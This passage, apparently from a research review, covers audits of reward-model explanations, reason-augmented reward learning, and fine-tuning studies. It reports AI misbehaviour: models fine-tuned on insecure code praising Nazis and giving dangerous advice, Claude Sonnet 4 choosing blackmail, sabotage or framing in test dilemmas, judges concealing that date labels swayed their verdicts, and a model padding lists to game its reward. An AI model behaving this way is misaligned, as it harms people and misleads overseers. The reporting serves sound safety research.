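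Gemini then identified the decisive factors in each reference reason, checked whether the reward model's explanation named them, and marked the two as matching or not. A vague remark that one answer was "more detailed" did not count as a match if the reference reason was a specific error in the other answer.

The audit produces three figures:

- Label accuracy is the share of all comparisons in which the reward model picks the right answer.
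- Spurious correctness is the share of those correct verdicts whose stated reason does not match the reference reason.
- Fidelity is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason are right.

They are related by

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, had a label accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and a spurious correctness of 59.0%, so its fidelity was 0.747 × 0.41 = 30.6%. In 1,000 comparisons, it would pick the wrong answer 253 times, the right answer with a matching reason 306 times, and the right answer with some other reason 441 times.

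The table shows some of the other results. "Reasoning" marks the versions of a model that reason at length before they answer.

| | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
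| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 72.5% | 34.9% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 44.8% | 27.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

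Spurious correctness ranged from 1.6% to 62.4%, while label accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than eight points across these models. More capable models generally gave matching reasons more often. Reasoning at length helped GPT-5, Claude and the small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with it on all three datasets.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues also tested whether these differences matter in RLHF. They trained two copies of the same small chatbot, one with RRM-32B as the reward model and one with Qwen3-14B. The two reward models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three datasets. Each chatbot earned +1 when its reward model preferred its answer to one written by another model, and −1 otherwise.

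The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot's average score on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

Only the verdict affected the reward, so the chatbot could not have learned anything directly from RRM-32B's poor explanations. RRM-32B must have given worse verdicts on the answers that came up during the chatbot's training than on the benchmarks. We would expect this from a reward model that relies on cues such as formatting, which training amplifies. But the two reward models also differed in size and training, so the experiment does not prove that spurious correctness caused the collapse.

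In a wider comparison, Lai and colleagues correlated the benchmark scores of seven reward models with the performance of the chatbots trained on them. On HelpSteer3 the correlation was 0.37 for label accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity, and the gap was similar on the other two datasets. Much of the gap comes from one very bad reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the paper's results give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The remaining six reward models are all versions of two base models, and their accuracies lie within four points of one another. Fidelity may well be the better guide to chatbot performance, but the evidence for this depends heavily on RRM-32B.

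### Counting the reasons a model recalls

The other audit, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measures how many of people's reasons a model finds. It also uses HelpSteer3, with 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, coding, science and mathematics, and languages other than English.

GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each comparison into separate points, dropped vague or subjective remarks, and merged duplicates. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. Each model under test then listed its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model matched these reasons to the experts' points and scored each match from 0 to 1 by how fully the reason covered the point.

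Each reason could match only one human point. Without this rule, a model could write "Response B follows the instructions better" and get credit for several specific faults at once. The score for one comparison is

total of the match scores / number of human points

and a model's rationale consistency is its average score over all the comparisons.

In one comparison, a user wanted powerful advertisements with the message "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. Answer A consisted of four slogans with hashtags. Answer B had three slogans under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. The experts preferred B and made four points:

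1. A never mentions the product's name, Tips.
2. A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
3. A goes over the limit.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also preferred B. The reasons o3-mini gave included that B's heading mentioned the character limit, that B used emoji, and that B labelled its options clearly. None of these matched a reason humans gave, so it scored 0 out of 4. It relied on B's claim to be short enough without checking the length of either answer. The larger model noticed that A was too long, that A never named the product, and that B omitted playing in advance. It missed only the hashtags and scored 3 out of 4.

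The fourth point is a fault in the answer that the experts preferred, so it cannot be a reason they preferred it. Rationale consistency therefore partly measures whether a model notices the same faults as people, whichever answer has them. It can also miss real reasons, because GPT-5's instructions were to keep only problems. If an expert chose a story because it was funny, that reason might not be on the list.

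Of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the best had a rationale consistency of about 0.4. The accuracy of o3-mini was close to that of o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

Wang and colleagues call the combination of accurate verdicts and poor reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this phrase usually describes a system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Here it implies no intent to deceive, and nothing in the results suggests that o3-mini had a better reason and hid it.

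### Why the two figures cannot be compared

Rationale consistency and spurious correctness measure different things, so a rationale consistency of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the model's verdicts rest on the wrong reason. Nor does it conflict with the spurious correctness of 5.6% that Lai and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro on the same dataset. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reason, with each verdict judged pass or fail. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that a model recalls, including in comparisons where it chose the wrong answer.

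Suppose the experts made four points about a pair of answers but based their choice on one of them, a factual error. A model that mentions only the error recalls one of the four points, but its verdict is not spurious because its reason matches the decisive one. If a model mentions the three minor points and misses the error, its verdict is spurious even though it recalls three of the four.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that one reward model recalled 54.1% of the reference evidence and that 22.5% of its correct verdicts were spurious. If missing evidence and spurious verdicts were the same thing, the second figure would have been 45.9%, the share of evidence the model missed.

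### Whose reasons the models have to match

In the study by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided which explanations matched them. It also had the lowest spurious correctness on every dataset. A model's explanations probably resemble other explanations by the same model, so this score is weak evidence that Gemini understands people's reasons, especially on the two datasets that contain no human explanations.

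Those two datasets have a more basic problem. Gemini was instructed to justify the winning answer and to look for important differences, such as accuracy, before minor ones, such as formatting. If a rater had picked an answer only because it was longer, Gemini would probably have found a more substantial reason. A reward model that correctly attributed the choice to length would then count as spuriously correct, while one that gave the same wrong reason as Gemini would pass.

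HelpSteer3 is better in this respect because the experts explained their choices themselves, although people can also be wrong about their own reasons. Every model in the audit had higher spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 than on RewardBench 2. This may be because human reasons are harder to match than Gemini's, but the datasets also contain different kinds of questions.

Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's judgement against people's on 53 comparisons from HelpSteer3 in which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly. Human annotators decided whether Qwen's explanation matched the reference reason, and Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs, where 1 means perfect agreement. This suggests that Gemini matches explanations to reference reasons reliably, at least for one model's explanations on one dataset. It does not test whether the reference reasons were right, because the annotators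 used the same ones as Gemini. Other judges would also have given somewhat different results. The best candidate Lai and colleagues found for a cheaper replacement for Gemini during training had an F1 score of 0.84 against Gemini's decisions on HelpSteer3.

Wang and colleagues' measure depends less on the choice of judge. They calculated rationale consistency twice, using a different language model for the matching each time, and the scores were almost identical (R² = 0.98). They also checked 93 of the lists of points by hand and judged them faithful to the experts' comments. The evaluated models ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons with a different group of annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

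Even so, a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person would do. The lists combine several experts' comments, and a single expert rarely mentions everything. In one comparison, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The merged list had three points against the losing answer: it claimed without evidence that the politician Geoffrey Howe might have called himself "mesmerised", it did not clearly deny the hypnosis, and it digressed into a discussion of metaphor. One of the three experts, as the paper quotes them, mentioned only the missing evidence and so would have scored 1 out of 3. The best models may therefore be closer to an individual person than 0.4 suggests.

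People can also have different good reasons for the same choice. Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalise a valid explanation that differs from the reference. They think this matters little in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave reasons that matched. But agreement among strong language models, which could come partly from similar training, does not show that a person with a different reason would be wrong.

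Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to both measures on these grounds, and add that an explanation can resemble the reference while resting on claims that are false. They propose to do without reference reasons and score an explanation on three qualities:

- soundness, meaning that its claims are true of the two answers and its inferences follow
- coverage, meaning that it deals with the issues that matter most
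- decision support, meaning that its claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An explanation with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas the average would be 0.63. The method still relies on a language model to list the issues that matter, so it replaces a reference reason with a reference list. It also cannot detect motive misattribution, because a sound and complete argument for the longer answer would score well even if the person had chosen that answer because it was friendlier. The method is adequate for a developer who wants good judgements.

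### Whether the stated reason decided the verdict

Both audits assume that a reward model's explanation gives the actual reason for its choice. If it doesn't, a matching explanation may come from a model that chose for the wrong reason, and a mismatched one may come from a model that chose for the right reason.

In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. The researchers labelled one answer in each pair as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It explained its choices in terms of qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the dates.

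*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six models. On creative writing, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first story by 71 percentage points, and the model never gave the date as a reason. But on the factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though the labels still changed their verdicts.

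Preferring a recent answer to a scientific question may be sensible, but then the explanation should mention the date. A larger problem is that these models were generally required to choose before explaining, so their explanations could hardly have guided the choice. Generative reward models write their reasons first, which at least allows the reasons to affect the choice.

Models seem less swayed by labels when they must record evidence before giving a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small models to compare two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older method's. The researchers swapped the labels and later revealed the correct ones. Models that gave a verdict straight away changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the correction. Models that first had to write notes with quoted evidence,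 and could not alter them afterwards, changed it 5% to 22% of the time. Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. When the pairs had no labels, the models that started with notes called at least 82% of them equal, which is the right answer for paraphrases, while the others almost never did. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they fully explain the verdict either. Sun and colleagues tested the smaller of Lai and colleagues' reward models, which had been rewarded in training for matching experts' reasons. On HelpSteer3, it chose correctly 70.4% of the time, but it chose correctly with the two answers in either order only 56.7% of the time. About one in five of its correct verdicts therefore depended on which answer came first. The explanation for such a verdict can match the experts' reasons perfectly and still be incomplete. The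 order may have affected the verdict directly, or it may have influenced which reasons the model gave.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether explanations change when the answers they describe change. They made small edits to one answer in about 1,000 pairs, for example to remove a fault. The basic version of Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of the edited issue in 64.5% of cases and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After training on explanations that scored well on the three qualities, it updated its assessment in 88.9% and repeated a false claim in 11.1%. A model that reads more carefully could still decide on other grounds, and Sun and colleagues say their tests do not show that the explanations reflect how the model decides.

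### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts, whatever the explanation. Lai and colleagues instead gave the model a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and its reason matched the reference, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used a hybrid reward that is zero if the verdict is wrong and otherwise equals the average precision of the model's list of reasons. Average precision is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come near the top. Suppose the experts made four points and the model lists five reasons, of which the first, third and fourth match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the experts' four points gives a reward of 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, the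 reward would be 0.36.

Chen and colleagues (November 2026) used a similar reward and limited how many of a model's claims could earn credit. When they removed the limit, the model learned to list 8.1 differences per pair of answers instead of 3.3, presumably because a longer list was more likely to include a match.

All three teams compared this kind of training with training on verdicts alone. In the table, lower is better for spurious correctness and higher is better for rationale consistency.

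| | Measure | Before | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows, even though accuracy held steady or rose. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy went from 74.5% to 75.1% while spurious correctness doubled. Wang and colleagues found that before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62% did, and with the hybrid reward almost none did.

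The 4.6% figure is not comparable with Lai and colleagues' 29.2%. Chen and colleagues used only pairs on which the human annotators agreed. They also used Qwen models to write the reference reasons for both training and testing, and the reward model was itself a Qwen model, so it had been trained to give the kind of reason the test required.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. On the creative-writing comparisons, the hybrid reward raised rationale consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17. Sun and colleagues trained a model without reference reasons, and the average precision of its reasons on Wang and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0.21 to 0.26. This is some evidence that sound explanations overlap with human ones.

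A model whose explanations get worse may still be reaching its verdicts on the same grounds. Training on verdicts alone doesn't reward good explanations, so the model may write less about those grounds. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Verdict accuracy is a better test. On two difficult benchmarks for reward models, training with Wang and colleagues' hybrid reward instead of on verdicts alone raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. When they used the larger model in RLHF, the resulting chatbot's score on creative writing rose from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on other hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the error margins for those two figures overlap.

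Lai and colleagues used each of their reward models to train a chatbot and averaged its scores on eight tests. The chatbot's average was 53.9 before RLHF. With the 14-billion-parameter reward models, it rose to 59.4 using the one trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 using the one trained on reasons too. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. However, on a test of following precise instructions, the chatbot trained with the smaller reason-trained model scored 26.9, down from 32.0 before RLHF.

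A model can benefit from such training without learning the raters' motives. Checking an answer's length or looking for factual errors makes verdicts more accurate, whether or not the raters did the same. Reference reasons also contain information that the choice alone does not, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

Both February audits covered models released by the start of 2026. The October and November measurements cover small reward models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. If more capable models still give mismatched reasons less often, as in Lai and colleagues' results, the strongest models of late 2026 should do so less often than GPT-5 did, but these figures cannot confirm it.

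## Experiments that supply the reason along with the behaviour

An audit can show that a model gave the wrong reason for a choice, but not whether the model would have learned better if given the right one. Several groups have tested this by keeping the behaviour the same and adding or changing the reason.

### A sentence that picks out a feature

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to pick up a box that is large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the person's choices fit a preference for large boxes or for red ones. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", it is clear that size was the reason. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses sentences like this to reduce causal confusion.

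A neural network turns each robot movement into a list of numbers, φ. A ready-made language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length, θ and ψ. The reward for a movement is φ·θ, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A list of numbers can also stand for a direction, so ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

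φ∥ = ((φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Suppose the lists hold only two numbers, the first for size and the second for colour, and θ = (1, 1). The reason "the cube is larger" is then ψ = (1, 0). If the chosen movement is (2, 3) and the rejected one is (1, 0), their rewards are 5 and 1. Size accounts for 1 point of the 4-point lead and colour for 3. ReCouPLe trains the network so that the size part predicts the choice by itself, and penalises the square of the remaining lead, which is 9 here. To reduce the penalty, the network has to describe the movements in a way that makes colour irrelevant.

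The directions in a real network are not labelled "size" and "colour". If the larger cube were always red, the network could learn to put redness along the direction for "the cube is larger", and nothing in the data would correct it. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the sentence giving the reason stayed the same, so only size fitted that sentence every time.

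The simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the researchers swapped the cubes' colours for the test. The table shows how often models trained on two tasks ranked a pair of movements correctly in that test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Picking up, measured positions | Placing, measured positions | Picking up, camera images | Pushing, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
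| Choices only, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Choices only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

With camera images, the models trained on choices alone misranked the picking-up movements five times out of six, so they had mostly learned to follow colour. ReCouPLe was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the other methods with measured positions.

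The gain came less from the stated reason than from the rule for using it, which discouraged the model from relying on the wrong reason. Every method already received task descriptions containing the words "the larger cube". In the tests with measured positions, adding the reason as an extra training target barely helped. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's penalty on the remainder, its average accuracy in those tests fell from 87% to 73%, about the same as without any reasons.

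ReCouPLe still ranked 78.3% of the picking-up movements correctly when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%. The benefit of including reasons was less consistent when the researchers trained on four tasks with measured positions. On pulling, ReCouPLe scored 86.0%, compared with 90.7% for the model trained on choices alone.

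The researchers also tested a task missing from the training data, moving an object to a target with no wall in the way. The training data covered pushing with and without a wall, and moving an object over a wall. ReCouPLe ranked 66.3% of the new comparisons correctly, compared with 54.7% without reasons, and robots trained on its rewards performed up to twice as well.

A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true. For the cubes, it always gave size as the reason. For the other tasks, it drew a reason from the parts of the true reward, favouring those that had contributed most to the choice. The results show how much correct reasons can help, but real people may give incorrect ones.

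### Asking about what a demonstration left out

A robot can also ask for the missing information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

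The usual noisy choice rule has one rationality constant for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. Someone who cares a lot (θ = 10) but hardly pays attention (β = 0.1) moves exactly like someone who cares a little (θ = 1) and pays full attention (β = 1). Different combinations of belief and desire can likewise produce the same behaviour.

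The robot looks for features the person may have neglected by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation among simulated people who did or did not attend to the feature. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not care about, such as distance from a fork. The robot then says which of the remaining features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

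When the robot learns from the two sets together, it assumes they reflect different patterns of attention. It uses a low β for the neglected feature and a high β for the others in the first set, and the reverse in the follow-up set. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this approach generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Each gave three demonstrations on each of two tasks under three conditions, in which the robot only asked for a demonstration, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Adding the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set changed the quality of the learned behaviour by −0.018, −0.016 and +0.021 respectively, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Naming the feature produced statistically significantly better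 results than the other two conditions, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range.

Most of the benefit came from the assumption about attention. Without the separate β values, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the result by −0.017, no better than the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But assuming that someone attended to the laptop is justified only if the robot has asked them to. The question may have been useful mainly because it gave the robot a way to interpret the answer.

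Participants interpreted even a direct question differently. When the robot expressed uncertainty about "distance to the laptop", some took this as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as possible. The study also told everyone in advance to care about all four features, and the robot always asked about the right one, so the study did not test what happens when a person is indifferent to a feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations.

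*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested whether language models generalise from the deeper values behind people's preferences or from shallow features that accompany those values. All the models tended to follow the shallow features. Even when explicitly told to generalise from the deeper values, they followed those values far less often than chance would predict.

### Insecure code with and without a stated purpose

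Researchers have run a closer test by fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant, without warning users, supplied code with security holes they had not asked for.

The training had effects beyond programming. The model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers to test questions about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers made the questions resemble coding tasks.

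The important comparison kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Because the assistant's answers were identical to those in the original insecure-code examples, the code alone cannot explain the difference.

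The protection was incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the questions as material for a class, in wording similar to the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

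### Whether the model inferred a bad motive

Betley and colleagues suggested that when the request gives a legitimate purpose, the model can explain the insecure code without assuming that the assistant is malicious. Without that purpose, the model would infer that it is imitating a malicious character and behave like that character elsewhere. If this is right, a system can misattribute motives during imitation, even when nobody asks it to infer them. But the experiment shows only that changing the request changed what the model learned.

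Later work complicates the explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added to every training example an instruction that called for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it for testing. For insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This is the opposite of a legitimate purpose, but it sharply reduced the broad misalignment that came from training on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

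The stated reason therefore does not have to be a good one. It may be enough that the behaviour seems to come from the instruction rather than the assistant's lasting character. Readers of the Castro essays made a similar, though only partial, allowance for the exam question.

A simpler explanation is that an instruction to behave badly makes examples of bad behaviour more predictable. As with reward models, training changes a language model less when the model already assigned the example a high probability, so it learns less about how to behave in general. Tan and colleagues found the same effect in a case that has little to do with motives. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Once they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but often kept the capitals.

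They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the instruction "You are Bob" worked almost as well as the direct instruction about Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, while a similar one that did not failed. These results fit the surprise explanation well, but they do not rule out an explanation based on motives, because a model would expect a malicious assistant to write insecure code.

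A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages what the model learned earlier about behaving safely. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model: one without safety training, one with it, and one later fine-tuned on insecure code. In the examples tested, the fine-tuned version gave harmful continuations about as much probability as the version without safety training did. Giordani also found that identical insecure code pushed the model's weights in different and sometimes opposing directions, depending on whether the user had stated a legitimate purpose.

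This shows that the stated purpose affects training directly, but doesn't establish that the model represents anybody's motive, since the difference in wording alone could have changed the updates. Some of the opposition may also come from the method. Giordani centred the updates before comparing them, and subtracting a shared average from two distinct groups makes them look more opposed than they are.

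The model may also learn to behave badly only when it sees something like the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, together with ordinary examples. When questions used the format of the training data, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time when tested without it, but close to 100% of the time when tested with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behaviour in some models, which is hard to explain if they had understood the training instruction as a reason.

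Two papers from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of inoculation that uses an invented word to mark the unsafe context. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a test prompt contained a related cue, and prompts that negated the original instruction often had the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective triggers put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return of the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning, though the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

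The method can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced broad misalignment by 75 to 90% by using it during reinforcement learning. Unlike in most of these experiments, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the training answers were its own and 21.6% if they came from another model. Both figures are for tests that included the training instruction.

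### Demonstrations that explain themselves

A model can also learn to imitate the reason along with the behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took such actions 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.

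The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values. The assistant still acted well, but it now often explained its actions, and the rate fell to about 3%. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller dataset in which users faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant advised them. This is better evidence that the reasons carried over, because giving advice is quite different from resisting a temptation to blackmail someone.

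Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their experiment does not fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions also changed the quality of the answers. For the advice dataset, most of the difference came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, and without that step the rate was 19%. A clean test would compare answers of equal quality with and without the reasons.

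Dubiński and colleagues came closer to this with DeepSeek-V3.1, which they trained on false trivia answers with an instruction to answer falsely as a game. When they repeated the instruction in testing, 18.4% of answers to other questions were misaligned. Training on answers from a model that had reasoned first reduced this to 6.3%, even with the reasoning removed. Keeping the reasoning, which typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, reduced it to 3.1%. The written reasons therefore halved the rate, but most of the drop from 18.4% came from other differences in the data.

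### When people misreport their reasons

A person's stated reason can help a system only if it is close to the truth. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that it may not be. In one of its experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*. Nobody mentioned position, and they instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

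Johansson and colleagues (2005) tested people's knowledge of their own choices more directly. They asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, so the effect depends on what the choice is about.

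Neither experiment shows that people's reasons are usually false. Position may have influenced the shoppers through something they knew. For example, someone who inspects four pairs from left to right may settle on the last. The pairs were also identical, so the shoppers had no real difference to report. The face experiment shows only that people can invent a reason when somebody misleads them about their choice. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues that found signs of such unspoken awareness in people's pupil size.

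Wu ran the same kind of test on 50 paid online workers who were comparing chatbot answers, the task that supplies data for RLHF. Each worker compared 20 pairs. On four of the pairs, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that labelled it as the worker's choice, and asked for a justification. The workers did not report 91% of the 200 swaps.

One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". But cases like this were a minority:

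| What the worker wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

The 91% therefore doesn't measure how often workers gave false reasons. They clearly justified the wrong answer in 21% of cases and more often wrote something that fitted their original choice. Language models did most of the classification, though Wu reports a manual check. Swaps were also hard to notice because workers saw only one answer when they explained their choice. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping both answers on the screen, but a reward model would still learn nothing from vague praise.

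Some raters may have no settled motive to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A better method of inferring motives would not help with those raters, because their answers may depend on how the question was asked.

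Using language models to supply the reasons has similar problems. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. Some objected only because they could reread their earlier explanation. When Wu left the explanation out, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%.

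A false reason could do more harm than no reason. Suppose a rater prefers an answer because it is friendly but writes that it is more accurate. An ordinary reward model might divide the credit between the two qualities. ReCouPLe would train the model to credit accuracy and would penalise it for using friendliness, the real reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's explanations may be unreliable, but do not test how many false ones their method can tolerate.

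## Records of real behaviour: hospitals, roads, news feeds and chatbot ratings

Most records of behaviour don't include the reasons for it. Hospitals record which treatment a patient received, and social media companies record which posts a user clicked on. When an algorithm infers a motive from such data, researchers can only look for further evidence that fits one motive better than another.

### Medical decisions with information missing

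In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data do not include blood pressure.

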